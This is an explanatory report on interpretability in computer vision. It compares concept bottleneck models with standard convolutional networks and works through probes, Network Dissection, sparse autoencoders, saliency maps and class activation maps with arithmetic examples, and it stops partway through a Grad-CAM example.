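# Concept bottleneck models and standard convolutional networks: interpretability, accuracy and the meaning of the intermediate representation

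## What are the two kinds of network, and how do they differ?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that turns an image into a prediction through many small arithmetic steps, using numbers learned from labelled examples. Usually each example pairs an image with an answer, such as a photograph with the name of a bird, and nothing else constrains what the network computes in between. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a network that must first score properties with human names, such as "curved beak" or "brown back", and then compute its answer from those scores alone. The hope is that a radiologist or a birder can check what the model based its answer on, and correct it. How well this works depends on how much accuracy the model loses by relying only on these scores, and on how closely the "curved beak" score reflects the beak in the image.

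### From pixels to species

A photograph of a black-billed cuckoo shows a slim North American bird with a brown back, white underparts and a slightly curved dark beak. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the paper that gave CBMs their name, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resized such photographs to 299 by 299 pixels. Each resized photograph consists of 268,203 numbers, because every pixel has a brightness value for red, green and blue. The grid of values for each colour is called a channel.

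The first layer of the network performs a convolution. It places a kernel, a small grid of weights (three by three, say, for each channel), over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, adds up the products and records the sum. It then shifts the kernel along and repeats this until it has covered the image. Suppose that on one channel the kernel's left column holds −1, its middle column 0 and its right column 1. Over plain sky with a brightness of 200 everywhere, the sum is 0. Where the dark beak (brightness 20) lies under the left column and sky lies under the other two, the sum is 3 × (200 − 20) = 540. This kernel responds to vertical edges with dark on the left and light on the right. Most networks then set negative sums to zero, and the resulting grid is a feature map.

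A layer with 32 kernels produces 32 feature maps, which the next layer takes as its input channels. Later kernels therefore combine edges and colours into more complex patterns. The edge kernel above is an easy example to picture, but in a real network, training sets the weights, and many kernels have no such simple description.

Feature maps also get coarser with depth. A kernel can move two pixels at a time instead of one (the step is its stride), and a pooling layer replaces each small block of a feature map with the block's maximum or average. Each number in a deep feature map therefore depends on a wide patch of the photograph, called its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives the width of that patch for a simple chain of layers. The width is 1 plus a term for each layer, which is the kernel width minus one,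 multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it. Three layers with kernels of width 3 and stride 2 give 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 pixels.

Modern networks have far more layers than that. Araujo and colleagues put the receptive field of two widely used CNNs at 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,311 for Inception-v3, the latter more than four times the width of the cuckoo photograph. Pixels near the centre of the field have more influence than those at its edge, but a number at the beak's position in a late feature map can still depend on the tail or the branch.

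Koh and colleagues used Inception-v3 for birds. Its last convolutional layer outputs 2,048 feature maps of the photograph, each with eight by eight positions, and a final pooling step averages each map into a single number. The resulting list of 2,048 numbers is the network's representation of the cuckoo, and it no longer records where anything was in the picture. In the simplest design, one more layer computes 200 weighted sums of the list, one for each species the network can identify. These raw scores are called logits. To convert them into probabilities, the network raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all 200 results.

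During training, the loss measures how wrong the network's output is. For classification, it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct species. For a photograph of a cuckoo, the loss falls from about 5.3 when the network spreads its probability evenly over 200 species to about 0.1 when it gives the cuckoo 0.9. An algorithm called backpropagation works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The training program then slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch of photographs. People call the result an end-to-end model because training adjusts the weights in every layer to reduce a single loss, calculated from the final output. This report calls it a standard model.

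The species name is the only label used in this loss. A feature map that responds to curved beaks will lower the loss, but so will one that responds to leafy twigs, if enough of the cuckoos in the training photographs are perched on them.

### The same network with one layer resized

Koh and colleagues convert a standard network into a CBM by choosing a layer near the end, giving it one unit per concept, and adding a second loss that trains each unit to predict the annotation for its concept. Their bird model has 112 of these units. For the cuckoo photograph, one unit outputs a logit for "curved beak" and another outputs a logit for a wing colour. A logit of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 that the concept is present, and a logit of −2 to about 0.12.

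A single layer of weighted sums then turns the 112 concept scores into 200 species logits. The model is *f*(*g*(*x*)), where the concept encoder *g* maps the image *x* to concept scores and the label predictor *f* maps concept scores to the label. For birds, *f* has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights, plus a constant for each species. A person can look up how much "curved beak" counts for or against "black-billed cuckoo".

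Both kinds of network compute intermediate numbers from a photograph and use them to predict a label. In a standard network, these can be any numbers that lower the training loss. A concept bottleneck model is trained to produce scores for named concepts and predicts the label from those scores alone, so someone who disagrees with a score can change it and recompute the label.

In Koh and colleagues' control experiment, the main standard model keeps the narrow layer of 112 units and drops only the concept loss. The two networks can therefore have the same layers and the same number of weights, but only the concept bottleneck model's units are trained to predict named concepts. This training requires concept labels as well as a species label for every photograph, though the finished model needs neither to classify a new one. There are several ways to order or balance the two losses, and the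 choice affects what information the concept scores contain.

### Explaining afterwards or building it in

The usual way to explain why a standard CNN classified a photograph as a cuckoo is post-hoc, meaning that the explanation is computed after the model has been trained. A saliency map highlights the regions of the photograph that contributed most to the cuckoo logit. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the network's frozen representation to test whether a feature such as beak shape can be read from it. Much of the appeal of these methods is that they work on existing networks without changing or retraining them.

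Post-hoc explanations are weaker because they are computed separately from the prediction. A probe may recover "curved beak" from the representation very well even though the species layer does not use that information. Koh and colleagues add that, even with an accurate probe, it is unclear how to alter the activations to change only the beak. That makes it hard to test whether the beak affected the prediction.

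A CBM computes the label from its concept scores, so it is easy to test how a score affects the label. For example, we can change "curved beak" from 0.88 to 0.12, run *f* again, and see whether cuckoo is still the top prediction. Koh and colleagues also trained a multi-task network, which predicts concepts and species side by side from shared features. Editing its concept scores does not change the predicted species, because the network does not use those scores to compute the species.

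The design guarantees only that the label depends on the concept scores. Training has to make each score mean what its name says, and someone has to check that it does. The obvious check, which Koh and colleagues rely on, is concept accuracy on photographs held out from training. They concede in a footnote that if the held-out images are skewed, a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still have high concept accuracy. For example, if nearly every curved beak in the collection belongs to a bird in foliage, a model that detects foliage will appear to detect curved beaks.

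### Attribute classifiers before deep learning

The two-stage idea is older than the deep networks that now implement it. Kumar, Berg and colleagues used it in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (2009) to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 separate classifiers for describable traits such as "eyeglasses", "wavy hair" and "smiling", using hand-designed measurements of colour and edges. A final classifier compared the trait scores of the two photographs. The individual trait classifiers were imperfect (64% accuracy for wavy hair, 95% for smiling), but together they cut the error rate on a standard face benchmark by 23.92% relative to the best earlier method.

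The same paper contains an early hint of a problem that CBMs also have. Kumar and colleagues argued that many cues to identity cannot be put into words, at least not concisely, so they built a second set of classifiers that score how closely part of a face resembles the same part of a reference person's face. These cut the error by 26.34%, slightly more than the named traits did. The two sets together cut it by 31.68%, so the named traits had left out some useful information.

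Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used attributes for a different purpose, to identify kinds of animal that were missing from the training photographs. They combined over 30,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with an existing table of how strongly people associate each kind with 85 attributes. A system that has learned to recognise the attributes can identify a new kind of animal if someone supplies its row of the table. The attributes describe each kind of animal rather than each photograph, a convention also used later in the bird data.

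End-to-end networks soon became more accurate than both approaches. According to Koh and colleagues, this gave the impression that one had to choose between accuracy and named concepts, and attribute models remained in use mainly where training examples were scarce. A few specialised systems returned to the idea in the late 2010s, including one for diagnosing retinal disease. The 2020 paper extended it to almost any deep network and was the first to study systematically what happens when a person corrects the model's predicted concepts.

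### The images behind the comparisons

Most of the evidence on CBMs comes from photographs of birds. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr. Crowdworkers marked the position of 15 body parts in each photograph and answered questions covering 312 yes-or-no attributes, most of them the colour, pattern or shape of a part. Belly colour alone accounts for 15 of these attributes. Identifying the species was hard for the methods of the time. Using hand-designed features, Wah and colleagues named the right species for 17.3% of photographs when they supplied the true part locations, and for 10.3% when the system had to find the parts itself.

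The attribute labels are noisy. A single non-expert crowdworker labelled each photograph, so one might mark a belly as red while another marked the same species' belly as rufous. Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are labelled "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which reduced the number from 312 to 112. Most later work uses this version of CUB, which Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, call the standard visual benchmark for CBMs. In this version, every photograph of a species has the same labels, so a cuckoo facing away from the camera can still be labelled as having a visible curved beak. This complicates any claim about where a concept score comes from.

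The second dataset in the 2020 paper comes from a medical cohort that NIAMS, the US government's arthritis institute, describes on its *Osteoarthritis Initiative* page. Researchers followed 4,796 people, aged 45 to 79 when they joined, for years with repeated imaging. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 of them, each of one knee at one visit. The model predicts a severity grade on a four-step scale.

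Radiologists had also scored 18 more specific findings, but eight were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays and so were too rare to learn. The remaining ten are bone spurs and hardening of the bone, each on the inner and outer sides of the thigh bone and shin bone, and narrowing of the joint space on either side. Each x-ray has its own labels, so two knees with the same grade can differ in their concepts. Radiologists use such findings to assign the grade, so the concepts come close to defining the answer, which makes the knees a favourable case for a bottleneck. The 112 bird attributes do not define species in this way.

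ImageNet is much larger and has no concept labels of this kind. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the version that most researchers use, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, and 50,000 validation images. Some CBMs are tested on ImageNet directly, with concepts from another source, but it is more often used for pretraining. Koh and colleagues took CNNs already trained to classify ImageNet and continued training them on images of birds or knees. This creates a small risk for the bird results, because Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that some CUB photographs also appear in ImageNet and that a pretrained network may have trained on test images. Both kinds of model in the 2020 comparison began from ImageNet weights, so the overlap is more likely to inflate both accuracies than to explain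 the difference between them.

### When the backbone stays frozen

Many recent CBMs use a large pretrained encoder with frozen weights, so training changes only the small layers that turn its representation into concepts and the concepts into a label. The encoder is often a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and, at each layer, computes how much each patch's representation should draw on those of the other patches.

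This changes what "standard model" means in a results table. Koh and colleagues compared their bird CBMs with a CNN that they had trained from pixels to species, adjusting every layer. With a frozen encoder, the natural baseline is a linear probe that predicts the label directly from the same representation. The gap between that probe and the CBM measures how much accuracy is lost by predicting through the concepts when the backbone is fixed. It doesn't show how either would compare with a network whose features were all trained for the task, and a CBM that matches its probe may still be less accurate than a fully trained end-to-end model.

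## What do the middle layers of a standard CNN represent?

The loss for a standard CNN penalises only wrong species predictions, so the 2,048 numbers that represent the cuckoo photograph can encode anything that helps the last layer predict the right species. Researchers have still found units inside such networks that respond to airplanes, snow or curved lines. Because no training label defined these units, researchers need to check how closely each one follows the concept and whether the network's answer depends on it.

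### Different numbers, same answer

Suppose the representation of a photograph has only two numbers, *h* = (3, 1), and the last layer's weights for "cuckoo" are (2, −1). The cuckoo logit is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Multiplying the representation by the matrix *A* = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which adds the second number to the first, gives *h′* = (4, 1). If we also change the weights to (2, −3), the logit is still 2 × 4 − 3 × 1 = 5.

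The same method works for every photograph. The matrix *A* is invertible (subtracting the second number from the first undoes it), so any weights *w* can be replaced with *w′* = *wA*⁻¹, which gives *w′h′* = *wA*⁻¹*Ah* = *wh*. The logits, probabilities and training loss therefore stay the same. If the first number used to measure "curved beak" and the second "leafy twigs", the first now measures a mixture of the two, and no test of the network's accuracy could reveal the change.

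There are infinitely many such matrices, and the label loss does not favor any one version of the representation. A CBM's concept loss does, because mixing twigs into the "curved beak" unit would make its predictions differ from the beak annotations and raise the loss.

### Why single neurons are still worth examining

The algebra above assumes that a linear layer acts directly on the representation. But most layers of a CNN are separated by a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so mixing neurons before it has a different effect from mixing them afterwards. For example, ReLU turns the values (1, −3) into (1, 0), and applying *A* then changes nothing. If we apply *A* first, we get (−2, −3), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and no choice of later weights can recover the first neuron's activity.

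Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, proved that the only invertible matrices that can be applied before a ReLU and undone by another matrix after it are those that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. For example, we can swap two neurons, or double one neuron's output and halve the weights applied to it in the next layer. To test this, they transformed one layer of a small trained CNN, froze everything up to that layer and trained the rest for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The network lost much less accuracy when they reordered and rescaled the neurons than when they applied a random rotation.

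The individual neurons of a ReLU network are therefore its preferred axes. This makes a neuron a sensible place to look for a concept, but doesn't guarantee that the neuron represents one.

### Matching units to a dictionary of concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) searched for concepts systematically. They assembled a collection of images labelled for scenes, materials, 584 kinds of object, 234 parts, 47 textures and 11 colours, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. They call one channel of a convolutional layer a unit. For each unit, they found the activation level it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the collection. They then enlarged its feature maps to image size and highlighted the regions above that level.

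The matching score is called intersection over union (IoU). For the concept "lamp", it is the area that is both highlighted and labelled "lamp", divided by the area that is highlighted, labelled "lamp" or both, with each area summed over the collection. A perfect match scores 1. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because if the highlighted area and the lamp area are equally large, an overlap of 8% of each is enough. They report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

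The results broadly fit the traditional account of CNNs, in which edges combine into textures, and textures into parts and objects. In AlexNet, an early deep CNN, colour and texture detectors dominated the first two convolutional layers, while more object and part detectors appeared in the fifth and last. For units that people could interpret, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where the collection's vocabulary of colours and textures did not describe most units well.

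*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined VGG-16, a CNN trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, or about one in twenty of the 1,825 concepts tested. One unit located airplanes, although the training labels included only scenes such as "runway" and "hangar". It outlined airplanes poorly, with an IoU of just 0.09, but was fairly good at indicating whether one was present. A threshold on its peak activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

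The philosophical critique *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even the best examples in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only 30%. In ResNet, the most interpretable network tested, only a small fraction of units exceed 4%, and about three-quarters of the concepts match no unit. These are fair objections to any claim that a CNN is a collection of named detectors.

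A lenient threshold could also produce matches by accident, and one of the 2017 experiments tests this. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. Later layers can undo a rotation, so the rotated representation supports exactly the same predictions. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. If the matches had come only from a lenient threshold, the random mixtures should have matched about as many concepts as the original units.

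Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on one without the ReLU at the output they examined. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in the ordinary network but not in the modified one, which had far fewer matched concepts even before rotation. This is as expected from the algebra, because without the ReLU nothing distinguishes a neuron's own direction from other directions.

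### Units that respond to unrelated things

Even a unit with a good match may respond to other things. Bau and colleagues (2017) describe a unit in GoogLeNet that responded to both horses and dogs, which one might call a detector for four-legged animals, and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets, a combination with no obvious name. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things.

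One explanation is superposition, which Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. There are too many of these directions for all of them to be at right angles to each other.

Two neurons can carry three features without confusion when only one feature is present at a time. Suppose the features' directions point 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds up the products and applies ReLU. If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0), so the sums for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the two negative sums into zero.

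Features interfere with each other when they occur together. If the first and second are both present at full strength, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two measures 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement works well only if the features are rarely present at the same time. It also makes the neurons hard to interpret. The first neuron's value depends on all three features, so on its own it seems to respond to several unrelated things, even though each feature has its own direction.

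### Texture, shape and what the training images reward

Other researchers have studied which visual cues CNNs rely on, without looking at individual units. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed these to people and to CNNs trained on ImageNet. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's.

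This preference depends on the training data and is not forced by the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object, and trained the same ResNet-50 on them. After this training, 81% of such answers matched the shape. Ordinary ImageNet training had favoured texture because it was good enough for identifying the objects. When they limited a related network to patches of nine by nine pixels, too small to show most objects' outlines, its top five predictions still included the right answer for 70% of ImageNet images.

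Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the widely accepted texture bias of CNNs in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the "texture" in the mixed images also contained colour and pieces of outline, that it covered the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes. Their experiment removes one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away fine texture, but 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled images.

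The contrast between 80% and 28% is less clear than it looks because, by Burgert and colleagues' own measures at nearly the same settings, the filter left about half of the texture, whereas the shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The comparison with people is more reliable because they saw the same shuffled images as the network. The result of a coarser three-by-three shuffle is also more reliable. That shuffle breaks up the outline of the whole object but keeps larger pieces intact, and the network lost only 17% of its accuracy.

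Both papers are therefore compatible with a standard ResNet-50 that relies heavily on small-scale detail, whether that detail is called texture or local shape. This reliance also depends on training, since the same architecture kept 62% of its accuracy under the six-by-six shuffle when trained with a more modern procedure. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, the type of image mattered too. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

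### Reading a concept with a probe

A linear probe can find a concept that lies along a direction rather than in a single neuron, because the probe takes a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer. The change of basis described above does not affect what linear probes can find, because if one probe computes a "curved beak" score from *h*, another can compute exactly the same score from *h′*.

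TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method from 2018, uses such a probe to measure how sensitive a prediction is to a concept. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", a user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and trains a linear classifier to distinguish the network's activations on the two sets. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped side. For each zebra photograph, the method then calculates whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the fraction of these photographs for which it would. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, count TCAV among the founding work on concept-based explanation.

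If the concept vector in the two-number example is (0.6, 0.8) and the weights are (2, −1), a step of size *t* along the vector changes the logit by (2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8)*t* = 0.4*t*, so the prediction is mildly sensitive to the concept. For a representation further from the output, the layers between it and the output are not linear and the sensitivity differs between photographs, which is why the score is a fraction.

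The vector represents whatever distinguishes the two sets of photographs. If most of the striped things stand on grass, it will partly represent grass. The method also requires someone to collect examples of every concept, which De Santis and colleagues consider a practical limitation.

To test how well a probe can recover the concepts that a CBM learns directly, Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on the layers of their standard models and compared the probes' scores with those of their bottleneck models.

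| | Probe on standard model | Bottleneck models |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: share of concept labels wrong | 0.093 | 0.031 to 0.034 |
| Knee x-rays: root mean square error | 0.68 | 0.53 to 0.54 |

For birds, this means the probe got about ten of the 112 attributes wrong per photograph, while the bottleneck models got three or four wrong. Most species lack most attributes, so a model can get many labels right by predicting "absent". The F1 score, which doesn't count correct absences, was 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probe. For x-rays, the average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.84 for the bottleneck models and 0.72 for the probe.

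The standard networks had therefore learned a good deal about the concepts without concept labels, but less than networks trained to predict them. Part of this gap is expected, because concept training adjusted every layer of the bottleneck models' encoders, while a probe is trained on a frozen representation. The bird result is also ambiguous, because all birds of a species share the same attribute labels, so a probe could predict the beak labels from features that identify the species. The x-rays were labelled individually, so they are a better test of whether the network represents the finding itself.

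### Reading a concept does not show that it is used

Suppose the second number in the representation (3, 1) measures exactly how curved the beak is, and the weights for "cuckoo" are (2, 0). A probe can read the curvature perfectly, but changing the second number to 0 or 100 leaves the cuckoo logit at 6 because its weight is 0. Shape may be a real case of this kind. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier studies that found shape information in the deeper layers of CNNs, although the networks did not consistently use it to classify.

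To show that a network uses a unit, researchers have to change the unit and see how the output changes. In 2020, Bau and colleagues did this by setting the output of units in VGG-16 to zero, without retraining the network. The four units most important for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the 20 most important units, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy across all scenes barely changed (from 53.3% to 52.6%). When they kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

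This is much stronger evidence than a matching score, and the pattern held across all 365 scenes, which shows that the units matter for these classes. It is weaker evidence that they matter because of the concept in their label, since switching off a polysemantic unit also removes its responses to other concepts. If the "snow" unit also responds to white walls, the experiment does not show which of the two responses the network needed.

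### Searching for features without a list

Network Dissection and probes can find only concepts that someone has labeled, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need labeled concepts. An SAE is a small network that converts a trained model's activations into a longer list of feature activations, most of which should be zero, and then reconstructs the original activations from that list.

De Santis and colleagues give the standard version. If *a* is the vector of activations, the encoder computes the features *z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*a* − *b*) + *c*), and the decoder computes the reconstruction *â* = *W*𝒹*z* + *b*. Training adjusts the two weight matrices and the constants *b* and *c* to minimise

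‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ × (sum of the features in *z*).

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises active features, with λ setting the strength of the second penalty. Other versions drop the second term and keep only the *k* largest features for each input.

The three directions in superposition show why this might work. An autoencoder with three features can use the three directions as its encoder weights. Given the activations (1, 0), it computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving (1, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies the first direction by 1 and gets back (1, 0). The autoencoder has turned two polysemantic neurons into three features with one meaning each. In practice, nobody knows the true directions in advance, so training has to find them from the activations alone.

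The first results from applying sparse autoencoders to CNNs came from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Its early layers contain a well-studied family of neurons that each respond to curves at a particular orientation, but some orientations are missing. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found additional curve features that fill gaps in the family and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with more consistent meanings. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied the method to the network's parallel branches. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) extended it to newer image encoders and to image generators, where changing the features steered the generated images.

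More recent work suggests that the autoencoders had split one continuous curve feature into pieces. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the curves in InceptionV1 using a method that groups directions into blocks, each of which switches on or off as a whole. A single block stayed active for curves at every orientation, and the position of the activations within the block gave the orientation. On this account, each neuron responds to a broad range of orientations within the continuous feature, and each autoencoder feature responds to a narrower range. In DINOv3, a recent transformer-based encoder, the blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when allowed 16.

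This complicates naming each feature. "Curve at 40 degrees" is a reasonable name for one slice, but the number of slices depends on the size of the autoencoder as well as on the network. A single score for "curve", on the other hand, would leave out the orientation.

### How good are names given afterwards?

Training does not give names to the features of a standard CNN, but some of the learned features, such as the airplane unit and the curve detectors, correspond to concepts that people can name. The common description of these features as having no human-named meaning is therefore too strong for the finished network. Researchers still have to test each feature individually to see whether it deserves the name it is given afterwards.

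The usual way to name a feature is to look at the images that activate it most. De Santis and colleagues automate this step to build CBMs from autoencoder features. They show a multimodal language model ten images that activate the feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not, five of which are chosen to look similar to the first ten. They still write that "a concept name is only a hypothesis". *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an aircraft classifier, adds that a coherent set of top images does not show that the feature influences the model's output.

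Chiaburu and colleagues tested how well such names predict a feature's activations. They divided images into a grid of 16 patches and had one model write a caption for each patch. A language model then proposed a concept from the captions of five strongly activating images and used it to predict the feature's activation on the patches of ten other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a perfect prediction scores 1. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image encoder and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though the autoencoders reproduced at least 89% of the variance in the activations.

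This failure may be partly due to the captions, which lose visual detail, and to the autoencoders, some of which were hardly sparse, with about half of their features active at once. Results for some individual features were much better. In a small survey about two features, most participants correctly described one as branches and the other as water, and their predictions correlated with the actual activations at 0.51 and 0.63 on average. The language model's correlations for the same two features were 0.66 and 0.88.

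Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with bird concepts in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained autoencoders on two transformer-based encoders and looked for features that were active on the same CUB photographs as each labelled attribute. An autoencoder may split "striped belly" into a feature for stripes and another for bellies, so they also allowed combinations of up to three features. Combinations matched better than single features. But with CLIP, the encoder used for the main results, every type of autoencoder stayed well below a linear probe trained on the attribute labels, so CLIP's representation contained more information about the attributes than the autoencoders had separated into features.

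Klotz and colleagues then used an image editor to change one attribute of a bird, such as replacing a solid breast with a spotted one, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. A feature that represents spotted breasts should switch on after this edit. For one common type of autoencoder, larger dictionaries of features matched the attribute labels better, up to 2,048 features, but the features' response to the edits peaked at a smaller dictionary size and then dropped sharply. Many of the better matches must therefore have come from something that tends to accompany the attribute in photographs, such as the rest of the species' plumage or its habitat.

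## What do saliency maps and class activation maps explain about a CNN?

A saliency map is a heatmap of the image regions that contributed most to a CNN's output. Making one doesn't require a labelled collection of images or a lot of guesswork, whereas working out what the units inside a standard CNN respond to takes one or the other. The definition of a contribution varies between methods, and some methods produce convincing heatmaps that barely depend on what the network has learned.

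### Gradients of the score

The simplest method, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits to Simonyan and colleagues, takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel. Training uses backpropagation to compute how the loss changes with each weight. This method uses it to compute how the cuckoo logit *S* changes with each pixel value, and the map shows the size of ∂*S*/∂*x* at each pixel. For a linear score such as *S* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, the gradient is (3, −2) for every image. In a deep ReLU network, the gradient depends on which neurons are active for that image, and it can differ sharply between neighbouring pixels, so the maps look speckled.

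SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the maps for many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. If *E*(*x*) is the map for image *x* and *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are *n* samples of noise, the smoothed map is (1/*n*) Σᵢ *E*(*x* + *g*ᵢ).

Averaging does not help with saturation. Suppose the contrast of the beak, *x*, raises the score only up to a point, so that *S*(*x*) = min(*x*, 1). At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, and the map shows the beak as irrelevant, although removing it would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image *x̄*, typically all black, to the photograph. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula as

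*E*(*x*) = (*x* − *x̄*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x* dα.

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The integral is 0.5, so the beak's value is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the amount by which it raised the score. With many pixels, the values add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness.

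With a black baseline, the factor (*x* − *x̄*) gives bright pixels more weight than dark ones. It is 20 for a beak pixel of brightness 20 and 200 for a sky pixel of brightness 200. A completely black pixel gets a value of zero, however much the network depends on it.

Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps are much crisper and often look like a line drawing of the bird, but they no longer show the gradient of the score.

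### Class activation maps

Networks that end as Inception-v3 does, with an average over each feature map and then one layer of weighted sums, allow a cleaner calculation. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) showed that the score of such a network splits exactly by position. Let *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the value of feature map *k* at row *i* and column *j*, *Z* the number of positions (64 for the cuckoo) and *w*ₖ the weight that connects map *k* to the cuckoo logit. Leaving out the constant term, the logit is

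*S* = Σₖ *w*ₖ × (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The order of addition makes no difference, so this equals

*S* = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ *M*(*i*, *j*), where *M*(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The grid *M* is the class activation map (CAM), and the logit is its average. Each class has its own weights, so it has its own map. For one photograph of a building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

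Many CNNs of the time had several dense layers after the convolutions, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace these with pooling and retrain, which usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points. To test whether the maps found the objects, they drew a box around the largest bright region. With a tuned rule for choosing boxes, their network had an error of 37.1% on ImageNet's localisation task, although it was trained only on the names of the objects. This was close to the 34.2% error of an AlexNet trained on hand-drawn boxes.

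Grad-CAM removes the need to retrain. With dense layers in between, no single weight connects a feature map to the logit, so Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used the average gradient instead:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*S*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*), and *L*(*i*, *j*) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)).

In a network that ends with pooling and a linear layer, raising any cell of map *k* by 1 raises the logit by *w*ₖ/*Z*, so αₖ = *w*ₖ/*Z*. The Grad-CAM map is then the CAM map divided by *Z*, with negative values set to zero. Rescaling the map for display cancels the division by *Z*.

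Take two feature maps, [[1, 0], [0, 2]] and [[0, 3], [1, 0]], with average gradients of 0.5 and −0.2. The weighted sum is

0.5 × [[1, 0], [0, 2]] − 0.2 × [[0, 3], [1, 0]] = [[0.5, −0.6], [−0.2, 1.0]],

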